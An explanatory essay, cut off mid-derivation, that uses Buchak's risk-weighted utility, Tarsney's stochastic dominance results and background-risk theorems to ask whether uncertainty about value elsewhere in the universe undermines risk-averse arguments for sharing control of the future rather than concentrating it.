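# Does uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe cancel risk-averse reasons for sharing control of the future?

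## The risk-averse case for shared control, and the reply from value elsewhere

Under shared control, or pluralism, many people or groups with differing values jointly determine how humanity's long-term future goes, while under concentrated control, one person or a small group determines it. Advanced AI gives the choice some urgency. In a summary of *How to make the future better*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, explains that with advanced AI, human labour soon loses its economic value, whoever can spend the most on computing has access to better thinking than anyone else, and a single person could in principle control an army or an entire economy.

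One argument for shared control appeals to risk aversion. A single ruler might turn out superb or dreadful, and nobody can tell in advance which, while many parties with differing values will more likely produce a middling outcome. A risk-averse person may therefore prefer shared control, even if she accepts that a single ruler would be better on average. The reply is that if she cares about the total value in the universe, she already faces uncertainty, perhaps enormous, about value that no ruler here can affect. Adding the risk of a single ruler to that uncertainty may not matter in the way she supposes.

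### A certain 40 against a toss for 100

Suppose a near-best future is worth 100 and an empty one 0. Shared control would guarantee a future worth 40, while a single ruler would bring about one worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. These figures are illustrative and measure how good the future is, not how much wealth or territory it contains.

The simplest way to compare the two is by expected value: multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results.

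EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Shared control has an expected value of 1 × 40 = 40. The single ruler has ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so the single ruler is better by this measure.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), for people who care about the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Put the possible values in order from the worst, v₁, to the best, vₙ. Start from the worst, which is guaranteed, and add each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

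REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting vᵢ or better, and r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. (Buchak's full rule uses utilities instead of values. The two versions agree if utility equals value.) With r(p) = p, the formula gives expected value. With r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of that improvement's value, so the ruler scores 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25. Shared control still scores 40 because its outcome is certain, so a person who follows this rule picks it. She would need about a 63 per cent chance of the near-best future to hand power to the ruler, compared with 40 per cent for someone who goes by expected value.

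The last comparison, stochastic dominance, is much more modest. Option A dominates option B if A gives at least as high a chance as B of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level:

P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every x, and P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for some x

Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads. But it still stochastically dominates the heads ticket, because both give a one-half chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

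Apply the test to the two ways of controlling the future and it comes out undecided.

| Level of value to reach | Chance under shared control | Chance under a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0, up to 40 | 1 | ½ |
| Above 40, up to 100 | 0 | ½ |

Shared control is more likely to reach modest levels of value and the ruler is more likely to reach high ones, so neither option dominates when nothing else is uncertain. (A more dependable ruler, who gave 100 or 40 with equal chance, would dominate.) Dominance alone therefore permits either choice here, and a cautious person can choose shared control without breaking any rule that nearly everyone accepts.

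The reply depends on dominance, which nearly everyone accepts. Tarsney's informal reason for accepting it is that however good an outcome the dominated option might bring, the other option is at least as likely to bring one that good. More formally, if A dominates B, one can rearrange A's payoffs among equally likely states of the world until A does at least as well as B in every state and better in some. Anyone who thinks that only the values and their probabilities matter, and not which state brings which value, then has no reason to choose B. Buchak's rule respects dominance too, so a follower of REU can reject expected value as a guide and still have to choose the ruler if that option turned out to dominate.

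### What "risk-averse" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different attitudes, and value elsewhere in the universe bears on each of them differently.

The mildest form comes from diminishing returns rather than an aversion to risk itself. Suppose the goodness of a future grows with the square root of the number of star systems that people put to good use. Then 1,600 systems give a value of 40, and 6,000 give about 77. If someone can have either 1,600 systems for certain or a coin toss between 6,000 and none, the toss has almost twice the expected number of systems but an expected value of only about 39. She should decline it even if she only maximises expected value. She looks cautious about star systems because each extra one adds less good than the one before. The running example already accounts for this, since 100, 40 and 0 measure value after any diminishing returns.

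A second person agrees about how much value each outcome holds, but her utility is a concave function of value, meaning that it grows more slowly than value does. If utility is again a square root, this time of value itself, shared control has a utility of about 6.3 and the ruler has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. This person therefore chooses shared control, and orthodox decision theory permits her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that even a total utilitarian, for whom the goodness of an outcome is its total welfare, may take any increasing function of that total as her utility and remain within expected utility theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the contrast with money. A person maximising expected dollars must turn down a sure $49 for a fair toss between $100 and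 nothing, while a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility may keep the $49.

Buchak's rule captures a third attitude. Someone who follows it can treat every unit of value as equally important and still give less weight to the ruler's 100, because she has only a 50% chance of getting it.

This attitude and the previous one respond differently when a fixed amount is added to every outcome. If the rest of the universe has a known value of 1,000, the scores for the follower of REU rise from 40 and 25 to 1,040 and 1,025, so that person's preference doesn't change. But the person with the square-root utility now prefers the ruler, because her utility curve is nearly straight around 1,000 and she is barely averse to a gamble of 100. She switches once the added value exceeds 22.5. Value elsewhere can change the preference of the follower of REU only if it is uncertain.

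Both attitudes count as risk aversion about total value, meaning aversion to spread in how good the whole universe is, but the mild attitude about star systems does not count as risk aversion in this sense.

### Who argues that spreading control is a hedge

Someone can choose a safe option without having any of these attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, who can prescribe a drug that will partly cure her patient or choose between two others. One of those would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. If a partial cure has a utility of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, the safe drug has an expected utility of 90 and picking blindly between the other two has 0. Jill chooses the safe drug because its expected utility is higher. Much of the case for spreading power works the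 same way, by giving reasons to think the safer option has the higher expected utility.

The language of insurance is most explicit in work on policy for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues for preserving a fairly wide distribution of power, at least to the extent that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. It suggests that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. The expected number of lives is one either way, so the preference has to come from how quickly further power loses its appeal. This is a hedge that protects each individual's share of power, but it doesn't yet establish how a person should feel about spread in the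 possible value of the universe.

Bostrom and colleagues come closer with an idea they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. In a future of vast wealth, a little generosity could satisfy a great many causes. For an extremely rich state, it might be crucial to give 0.1 per cent of its income in foreign aid rather than zero, but fairly unimportant whether it gave 1 per cent or 10. They conclude that the top priority would be to minimise the chance of ending up with no altruism, even ahead of maximising the expected amount of it. As in the star-system argument, the reasoning is that the first small share of resources does most of the good, so an ordinary maximiser of expected value would protect that share just as carefully as a risk-averse person would.

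They also don't think shared control is the only way to secure it. Many actors with some real influence each would be enough, as would one extremely powerful actor with a little generosity. They even want a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, to be feasible in case the world could not otherwise avert a catastrophic coordination failure.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for shared control on different grounds in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They start from the view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve, so somebody probably has to aim at that range. They doubt that most people would come to agree on the right moral view and act on it. If most would, they note, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of leading to a mostly great future. Their main hope is that some minority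 finds the right view and bargains with everybody else, who may care little about what that minority wants. Concentrated power makes this less likely, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view. Their objection to a single ruler is therefore that a mostly great future is improbable under him, which lowers the expected value of his rule and so matters fully even to someone who is risk-neutral.

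They also warn that when many groups bargain, some may threaten to create things that others find terrible. Even a small amount of resources spent on carrying out such threats could cancel much of the good, so shared control does not guarantee 40.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates the gap between expected value and risk with a model of three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct values and are strongly committed to them, rivals want the same resources for incompatible ends, and easygoing people care little about distant galaxies and leave most of space to the other two groups. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler chosen at random then has a one-in-10,000 chance of bringing about the best future, worth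 100 on the scale used above, and otherwise brings about nothing of value. The expected value of his rule is 0.01.

With N powerholders, the expected value is 50 multiplied by the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival. A thousand powerholders give about 9, ten thousand about 43, and a hundred thousand almost 50. After that the average stops rising, and further powerholders only make the share more predictable. It typically differs from one half by about 11 percentage points with a hundred thousand powerholders and by about 3.5 with a million. Only beyond a hundred thousand would risk aversion about total value give a separate reason to spread power further. Forethought notes the fall in variance but gives it no extra weight, because the whole analysis assumes that the correct moral view is linear in resources.

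In the same model, spreading control can fail as a hedge if there is a fourth type, the destroyer, who wants to ruin everything and can do it alone. If one person in a million is a destroyer and there are a million powerholders, the chance that none of them is a destroyer is only about 37 per cent. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one actor could ruin everything. Taking all the models together, it puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000, and it suspects that the true figure is higher because of considerations outside the models, such as the unfairness of extreme concentration.

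Other writers base the case for sharing control on bargaining, and their arguments don't require anyone to dislike risk. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours a relatively wide distribution of power, because people who each care a little about some shared moral cause can all gain by agreeing to fund it together. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that rivals may do better "in expectation" by compromising than by fighting for everything.

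A cautious person needs this argument only where the ruler has the higher expected value. The example assumes that he does, but anyone persuaded by the bodhisattva model would reject that assumption. The example is also extreme because the ruler brings either 0 or 100. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the idea that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. A cautious person has less to fear from a ruler whose possible outcomes are closer together. If he brought 70 or 30 with equal chance, his expected value would still be 50, but his REU would rise to 30 + ¼ × 40 = 40, the same as for shared control.

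### The reply from value elsewhere

All the values so far are foreground value, which depends on the choice of controller. Background value is the value of everything else in the universe, such as the lives that people and animals have already lived and whatever happens in places that nobody from Earth will ever reach. It is the same whichever option one picks, and nobody knows how large it is, or even whether it is good on balance. Tarsney explains the distinction with a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings. She cares about her total wealth at retirement, which is the value of the fund plus the value of everything else she owns, and she is uncertain about both.

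The reply is that the cautious person is wrong to compare a certain 40 with a coin toss between 100 and 0. If total value is what matters, she is choosing between an unknown background plus 40 and the same background plus either 100 or 0. If the background could lie anywhere in a range of many thousands, choosing shared control leaves her with almost all the risk she had before and lowers expected value by 10. Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates. Anyone whose rule respects dominance, including a follower of REU, must then choose the ruler, however cautious they are.

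This conclusion is striking because the principle behind it is so weak, and it is appealing partly because the usual theories constrain caution so little. Tarsney observes that orthodox expected utility theory does not by itself tell a person to prefer a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 probability of saving 10. Background uncertainty might supply the missing constraint. But he adds that when an option's lead in expected value comes from a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff, dominance requires far more background uncertainty. This limit doesn't apply to a ruler with an even chance of success, but it might apply to one whose whole appeal lay in a tiny chance of a near-miraculous future.

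To judge the reply, one first has to know which decision rule the cautious person follows. If the ruler dominates, the choice of rule hardly matters, since all the serious candidates agree. If he doesn't, square-root utility and REU can give different verdicts on the same background, so each needs its own calculation. Other arguments for maximizing expected value don't rely on the background. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the highest expected value if they considered the larger series of decisions to which each decision belongs. That seems less reassuring for a decision that may settle the whole long-term future, because its result could outweigh the rest of the series.

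The reply also depends on the amount of background uncertainty. If the background might vary by only 5 either way, the choice looks much as it did in the table. How much uncertainty is enough depends on the gaps of 40 and 60 between the foreground outcomes, and whether actual uncertainty about value elsewhere reaches that level is partly an empirical question.

Tarsney also assumes that foreground and background values add up, and that the background is independent, meaning that neither the option chosen nor its outcome gives any information about value elsewhere. Independence would fail if a terrible ruler on Earth were evidence that rulers elsewhere tend to be terrible too. The bad foreground outcome would then tend to come with a bad background, and the background could make the gamble worse for a cautious person.

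A person may also deny that value elsewhere in the universe should affect her decision at all. She may be averse to risk in the difference her act makes compared with doing nothing, and that difference does not depend on how much value exists elsewhere.

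## Testing whether the riskier option becomes dominant

Neither shared control nor the ruler dominates when nothing else is uncertain, so the reply depends on whether adding the same independent background uncertainty to both options makes one of them dominant.

### How a background can make a gamble dominant

Tarsney explains the mechanism with the Basic Gamble, which has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble has an expected value of half a life, but on its own it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing rules out causing a death.

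Suppose that the person choosing cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives, and doesn't know the value W of everything else. For any threshold x, if the gamble's outcome is +2, it raises the total to x or more whenever W is below x by at most 2. If the outcome is −1, it brings the total below x whenever W is at least x but less than x + 1.

chance gained = ½ × P(x − 2 ≤ W < x)

chance lost = ½ × P(x ≤ W < x + 1)

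If the gain exceeds the loss at every x, the gamble dominates.

The range of backgrounds in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. How much probability each range holds depends on the background's density, which measures how much probability lies near each value. Suppose the density has a single peak. For thresholds above the peak, the wide range is nearer the peak, so it holds more probability. For thresholds below the peak, the narrow range is nearer and has the higher density, but it can hold more probability than the wide range only if the density more than doubles within a distance of 3. If the density never changes that fast, the gamble dominates.

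A Laplace distribution makes this easy to calculate, because its density falls away from the centre at a constant proportional rate:

g(w) = (1/2λ) × exp(−|w|/λ)

The background scale is λ, and the standard deviation is about 1.41λ. The density changes by a factor of at most exp(d/λ) over a distance d, so it at most doubles over a distance of 3 lives if λ is at least 3/ln 2, or about 4.3 lives. That is very little uncertainty for someone who cares about the whole world.

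Tarsney then makes the gamble less attractive to see how closely dominance follows expected value. The chance of causing one death stays at one half, the chance of saving two lives is p, and otherwise nothing happens. The gamble has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.25. With a Laplace background whose 95 per cent interval runs from 500 lives below its centre to 500 above (λ ≈ 167), the gamble dominates once p exceeds about 0.25226. The two thresholds are nearly equal, even though he considers this background implausibly small for anyone who cares about total value. With a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, and the same 95 per cent interval, the threshold for dominance is about 0.25969.

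The centre of the background distribution doesn't affect the test, because moving it shifts the totals under both options by the same amount. To apply the test, a person only has to know how uncertain she is about the value of the rest of the universe, not whether it is good or bad on balance.

### The ruler against a certain 40

The same reasoning applies to choosing who controls the future. Shared control gives 40 for certain, so switching to the ruler changes the total by +60 or −40 with equal chance. For any threshold, the gain lifts the total over it across a range of background values 60 wide, and the loss drops the total below it across a range 40 wide.

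If value elsewhere in the universe follows a Laplace distribution centred at 0, we can compare the options by the probability that the universe's total value is at least 0.

| Background scale λ | Chance under shared control | Chance under the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 65.8% |
| 122 | 63.98% | 63.99% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| 500 | 53.8% | 54.5% |

Shared control is more likely to reach 0 when λ is 50 or 100, and the ruler is more likely to reach it when λ is about 122 or more. For a Laplace background, checking the threshold of 0 is enough to test for dominance. Below the centre, the density changes at a constant proportional rate, so the ratio of gain to loss is the same at every threshold from 0 downwards. At thresholds above 0, the ruler does relatively better.

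The ruler's lead in the last row is less than one percentage point because a wider background spreads his advantage over more levels of total value, leaving less of it at each one. His lead summed across all levels is always 10, the difference in expected value. A cautious person who still wants shared control would have to explain why she prefers an option that is less likely to reach any given level of total value.

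### Three theorems

The table illustrates a general result that Tarsney and a group of economists discovered independently. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove the version that assumes least about the options. If two options have finite and unequal expected values, some independent background makes the one with the higher expected value dominate. An independent background can make an option dominate only if that option has the higher expected value.

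Pomatto and colleagues start their proof from the fact that, averaged over all levels of value, the option with the higher expected value has the better chance of reaching a given level. A diffuse background averages the differences in these chances across neighbouring levels, which favours that option around any particular level. It is harder to find a single distribution that does this at every level, including extremely low ones, and they construct one to suit the pair of options in question. Their theorem therefore shows that dominance is possible for the ruler, but leaves open whether the background a person actually faces would produce it.

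They also show that adding more independent noise never undoes dominance. The background has many parts, so if one part is independent of the rest and uncertain enough to make the ruler option dominant, that option stays dominant whatever the distribution of the rest.

Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem applies to a given background. First, compare the two options' chances of reaching each level of foreground value, and add up the leads on each side. Shared control leads by ½ over a range of 40, which makes 20. The ruler leads by ½ over a range of 60, which makes 30. The ratio of upside to downside is therefore 30/20 = 1.5. The ruler dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes within the full range of foreground outcomes, which is 100 here. For a Laplace background that factor is exp(100/λ), so the condition is:

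1.5 > exp(100/λ), or λ > 100/ln 1.5 ≈ 247

As we stretch the background distribution without changing its shape, the factor on the right approaches 1. Any lead in expected value is then eventually enough to make the riskier option dominant, provided the tails do not thin out too fast.

The table shows that 247 is about twice what the ruler needs. Tarsney's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary here, because it allows for a worst case in which the density stays at its lowest wherever the ruler helps and at its highest wherever he hurts. A Laplace density changes gradually across both ranges, so it doesn't reach that worst case.

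Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, remove this waste for a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. They compare a measure of the background with a measure of the gamble. For the background, they find the greatest proportional rate at which its density g ever rises and take the reciprocal:

exponential size = 1 / (greatest value of g′/g)

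For a Laplace distribution this is simply λ. The gamble's measure is its riskiness index R, which the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano introduced. For a gamble X with a positive expected value and some chance of a loss, R is the positive number that satisfies:

E[exp(−X/R)] = 1

The theorem is that accepting the gamble dominates refusing it whenever R is no greater than the background's exponential size.

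The index R is the risk tolerance at which a person with exponential utility is indifferent between the ruler's gamble and shared control. Her utility from a total value v is −exp(−v/c), where a larger c means that she is more tolerant of risk. If c = 100, she values the gamble about the same as a certain 38, so she refuses it in favor of the 40 from shared control. If c = 150, she values it at about 42 and accepts.

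### Calculating the riskiness of the ruler

Relative to shared control, X is +60 or −40, so R satisfies:

½ exp(−60/R) + ½ exp(40/R) = 1

Both exponents are multiples of 20/R, so let u = exp(20/R). Multiplying by 2 turns the equation into u⁻³ + u² = 2, and multiplying by u³ then gives:

u⁵ − 2u³ + 1 = 0

One solution is u = 1, which would make R infinite and can be discarded. Dividing the left side by u − 1 leaves:

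u⁴ + u³ − u² − u − 1 = 0

This has only one positive solution, u ≈ 1.1787, and so R = 20/ln 1.1787, which is about 122.

A Laplace background therefore makes the ruler dominate if λ is at least 122. At that threshold, its standard deviation is about 172, and its 95 per cent interval extends about 364 on either side of the centre, which is less than the value of four near-best futures. A logistic background, which looks more like the normal bell curve but has exponential tails, needs a standard deviation of about 221. These calculations don't show whether real uncertainty about the rest of the universe is this large.

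The result depends heavily on the size of the ruler's lead in expected value. If shared control guaranteed 45 instead of 40, his lead would fall from 10 to 5 and R would double to about 248.

The proof is short when the background value follows a Laplace distribution. Let G(a) be the chance that the total value under shared control is at most a. Under the ruler, that chance is the average of G(a − X) over his two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The ruler's option dominates shared control if this average is at most G(a) for every a.

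Measure a from the centre of the distribution under shared control, and let y = exp(a/λ). The Laplace formula then gives G(a) = φ(y), where:

φ(y) = y/2 if y ≤ 1, and φ(y) = 1 − 1/(2y) if y > 1

This function climbs in a straight line and then flattens out, so it is concave. For a concave function, the average of its values at several points is at most its value at the average point. Hence:

E[G(a − X)] = E[φ(y × exp(−X/λ))] ≤ φ(y × E[exp(−X/λ)]) ≤ φ(y) = G(a)

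The last inequality holds because E[exp(−X/λ)] is at most 1 whenever λ is at least R.

The same argument shows that 122 is an exact boundary for a Laplace background. At low thresholds only the straight part of φ matters, so the first inequality becomes an equality. If λ is less than R, then E[exp(−X/λ)] is greater than 1, and for every such threshold the ruler leaves a higher chance of ending up below it. Mu and colleagues prove the general theorem the same way, treating the background's cumulative distribution as a utility function and showing that it curves in the required direction.

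If shared control is itself a gamble, both options are risky and the simple comparison with R no longer applies. Mu and colleagues prove that the option with the higher expected value still dominates under any background whose density changes slowly enough on both sides, but how slowly it must change depends on the two options being compared. Tarsney's condition also covers this case and gives a definite number.

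### What people do with small gambles

Mu and colleagues developed the theorem to explain a puzzle about money. Many people turn down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. But anyone whose choices respect dominance must accept that bet if the rest of her wealth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of $156 for a Laplace distribution or $200 for a logistic one. Someone with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of roughly $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

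Many wealthy people don't follow the theorem either. Barberis, Huang and Thaler found that 71 per cent of a group of American bank clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, rejected a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. If their background risk had a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of $7,785 would be enough to make accepting the gamble dominant. Mu and colleagues conclude that such people either violate dominance or consider each gamble separately from the other risks they face, which is known as narrow framing.

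The preference for a certain 40 over a coin toss for 100 could have the same origin. Readers who see only these numbers may compare the two futures as if nothing else existed, and this may explain much of the intuition that shared control is safer. The intuition could still be right, since someone might have principled reasons for leaving the background out. But someone who says she cares about the value of the whole universe can't rely on an intuition she formed by considering only a small part of it.

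### Why the tails of the background matter

Even great uncertainty about background value may not make giving the ruler control the dominant option. If background value is normally distributed, giving him control never dominates sharing it, however large the standard deviation.

This happens because a normal density changes by a larger proportion over a given distance the further it is from the mean. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it changes by about half a per cent over the first 100 units from the mean, but by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 units around 10,000 below the mean. Far enough down, the density rises so steeply towards the mean that the upper 40 units, where the ruler hurts, outweigh the lower 60, where he helps. Shared control then has the better chance of avoiding those extremely low totals.

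A person with exponential utility provides a neat proof. When an independent background W joins the gamble X, her expected utility splits into two factors:

E[−exp(−(W + X)/c)] = −E[exp(−W/c)] × E[exp(−X/c)]

The factor that contains W is the same whichever option she picks. With a normal background it is finite and positive, so it can't change her ranking. If c is 100, she refuses the ruler with no background and still refuses him with a normal background of any size. More total value always gives her more utility, so she would never refuse a dominant option, which means the ruler doesn't dominate.

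Mu and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the result for Laplace backgrounds, even though her attitude to the gamble shouldn't depend on those backgrounds either. With a Laplace background, the factor containing W is finite only if c is greater than λ. Suppose λ is at least 122, so that the ruler dominates. If c is greater than λ, it is also greater than 122, so she accepts the ruler anyway. If c is λ or less, her expected utility is minus infinity under both options, so the formula no longer ranks them. But if λ were only 100, someone with c = 110 would have a finite expected utility and would still refuse the ruler, as the exact boundary implies.

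With a normal background, the ruler fails to be dominant only because of extremely unlikely outcomes. If the standard deviation is 1,000, shared control has the advantage only at totals more than about 8,200 below the mean, and the chance of a total that low is less than one in a thousand trillion. The person with c = 100 refuses the ruler because her utility function gives overwhelming weight to such outcomes. Most of her expected disutility comes from backgrounds around 10,000, or ten standard deviations, below the mean. Few people who describe themselves as cautious have anything like this in mind. But her attitude is consistent with respecting dominance, so the claim that every cautious person must choose the ruler is false if the background is normal.

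Dominance can be just as sensitive in the other direction. Suppose the background has a 99 per cent chance of coming from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of coming from a Laplace distribution with λ = 1,000 and the same centre. The background's exponential size is then about 320, well above 122, so the ruler dominates. He wouldn't if the background were purely normal. Pomatto and colleagues build their backgrounds in the same way, mixing a normal distribution with an arbitrarily small share of a heavy-tailed one.

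The drawback is that a nearly normal background may need a much larger standard deviation. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, their construction has a standard deviation of $3,525, with 99 per cent of the weight on the normal part. A Laplace background would need only about $85. The result therefore depends both on how uncertain the rest of the universe is and on how the probabilities decline towards the worst possibilities, about which nobody has much direct evidence. Someone who gives even a small probability to a heavy-tailed model of the universe will tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution overall, since thin-tailed models add almost nothing to the probability of extreme outcomes. This favours the reply, though it makes a supposedly undemanding principle depend on very remote possibilities.

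A floor under total value would also change the result. Mu and colleagues consider people with limited liability, who can lose everything they own but no more. With such a floor, the lowest part of the tail no longer matters, and a normal background can be enough to make the riskier option dominant. If the floor lay 10,000 below the mean under shared control, a standard deviation of about 1,100 would make the ruler dominate. The moral equivalent would be to treat all universes below some level as equally bad, which is hard to combine with caring about total value because further suffering below that level would count for nothing.

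### Tiny chances of enormous value

Dominance is harder to reach if the ruler's whole appeal is a tiny chance of an astronomically good future. Tarsney's Necessity Theorem limits how much any background uncertainty can help such a gamble become dominant.

Consider foreground value alone, and let Δ(x) be option A's chance of reaching level x minus option B's. Let Δ⁻(x) be the size of A's deficit where A is behind, and 0 elsewhere. If A dominates B once the background W is included, then:

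greatest value of Δ(x) > greatest value, over all t, of E[Δ⁻(t − W)]

The left side is the most that A raises the chance of reaching any given level of foreground value. The right side is the most that A lowers the chance of reaching any given level of total value, before counting its gains. For the even-chance ruler, the left side is ½ and the right side is ½ times the probability that the background falls in its most likely 40-wide range, so he always passes. For a ruler whose chance of success is p, the left side is only p, however good the future he might bring about.

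To see the effect, let the background be Laplace with λ = 1,000. The condition becomes:

p > (1 − p) × (1 − exp(−20/1,000))

A ruler with less than about a 1.9 per cent chance of success therefore can't dominate a certain 40, whatever the prize. Passing this condition doesn't guarantee dominance, and for a Laplace background the riskiness index gives the exact requirement. If success is worth V and failure 0, the ruler dominates when:

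p × (1 − exp(−V/λ)) ≥ 1 − exp(−40/λ)

With V equal to a million, he needs a chance of about 3.9 per cent for the riskier option to become dominant. His expected value exceeds 40 once his chance exceeds 0.004 per cent, so dominance requires a chance nearly a thousand times as high. Raising V to a billion would divide the chance needed for that expected value by a thousand, but would not change the chance needed for dominance.

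The more uncertain the background value is, the smaller the chance of success the riskier option needs to become dominant. For a prize that is vast compared with λ, the required chance is roughly 40/λ, so a ruler with a one-in-a-million chance of success would dominate only if λ were at least about 40 million. Tarsney gives a similar rule of thumb for choosing between a sure benefit and a long shot. The long shot cannot dominate if its chance of success is below roughly the sure benefit divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If the sure benefit is 10 lives and that width is a billion lives, the threshold is around one in 100 million.

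The two standards can set very different thresholds even when the prize is less extreme. His altered version of the Basic Gamble still has a one-half chance of causing one death, but now offers a chance p of saving 2,000 lives. With the same ±500 background as before, it has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.00025, but dominates only once p exceeds about 0.0030, about twelve times the first threshold.

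### Dominance as a requirement and as a complete theory

Nearly everyone accepts that one shouldn't choose a dominated option. Tarsney notes that economists replaced the original version of prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, largely because it allowed dominated choices. The few philosophical challenges to the principle concern special cases, such as gambles without a finite expected value and outcomes that no one can compare.

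Tarsney also defends the much bolder claim that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options, so a person may rationally choose any option that no other option dominates. He calls this position radically revisionary and knows of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski.

The bold claim is attractive because it agrees closely with expected value in ordinary choices, as long as the background is uncertain enough, but is permissive about long shots. In the case known as Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. If you doubt him, he promises a bigger one. If you maximise expected value, you must eventually hand over the wallet, unless your confidence in the promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows. On Tarsney's theory, once your confidence drops below the threshold set by your background, no increase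 in the reward can oblige you to pay.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls the bold claim absurd because, on his reading, it leaves the merit of a decision undefined whenever neither option dominates. Tarsney himself says that both options are then permissible, but this is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks one of them is plainly better. Without background uncertainty about unrelated matters, the theory constrains a single choice no more than orthodox expected utility theory does. Sempere would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

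Such cases could include the choice between the ruler and shared control. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that on at least one plausible model of the distant future, its total moral value has no defined expectation. With a Cauchy background, the expected total is likewise undefined under both shared control and the ruler, so we can't rank the two options by comparing expectations, but we can still test for dominance. The ruler dominates if the background's exponential size is at least 122. For a Cauchy distribution, that size equals the scale parameter, which is half its interquartile range. Wilkinson would rather extend expected value theory by comparing the two options at matching points of their probability distributions. If one option dominates, it is at least as good at every such point, so the two approaches don't conflict here.

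*Exceeding Expectations* is a working paper from 2020. In 2025, Tarsney published what appears to be its successor, *Expected Value, to a Point*, in the journal *Noûs*. The new subtitle, *Moral Decision-Making Under Background Uncertainty*, is narrower than the old one, which presented dominance as a general decision theory. Wilkinson cites the 2025 article among the arguments for risk neutrality in moral choices.

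The reply to the cautious person needs only the modest requirement. If background value follows a Laplace distribution with λ above 122, she must choose the ruler whether or not dominance is the whole of rationality. The bold claim that it is the whole matters when λ is smaller. At λ = 100, she may choose either option if she accepts that claim, but if she rejects it she needs a further rule to decide.

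## Testing a particular risk-averse rule when dominance fails

With a Laplace background, the ruler dominates only if λ is at least about 122. If the rest of the universe is less uncertain than that, dominance doesn't rule out either option for a cautious person. But the particular risk-averse rule she follows may still favour the ruler at a much smaller λ. To find out, we have to apply that rule with the background included.

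### How Buchak's rule treats a small gamble

Let S(t) be the chance that total value is at least t. When the total can take any value, the difference in REU between options A and B is:

REU(A) − REU(B) = ∫ [r(S_A(t)) − r(S_B(t))] dt

Now add a small independent gamble X to a background W with density g. A gain of x lifts the total over t if the background falls short of t by no more than x, which has a probability of about x × g(t). Losses work the same way in reverse, so the gamble changes the chance of reaching t by about E[X] × g(t). The slope of r converts this into a change in REU:

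REU(W + X) − REU(W) ≈ E[X] × ∫ r′(S(t)) g(t) dt

As t rises, S(t) falls from 1 to 0 at the rate g(t). The integral is therefore the total amount by which r rises:

∫₀¹ r′(p) dp = r(1) − r(0) = 1

So the gamble adds about E[X], whatever r is. A risk-averse follower of REU gives more weight to value gained when the total is low and less when it is high, but these weights average 1 across the background. A small independent gamble is just as likely to pay off when the background total is low as when it is high, so she values it at about its expected value.

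### The ruler's score at different levels of uncertainty

The ruler's gamble is small only if the background is wide, so we also need to know how quickly the approximation becomes accurate. For r(p) = p² there is a shortcut. If we draw the total twice, independently, the chance that both draws reach t is S(t)². REU is then the expected value of the lower draw, which equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them:

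REU = E[min(T₁, T₂)] = E[T] − ½ E|T₁ − T₂|

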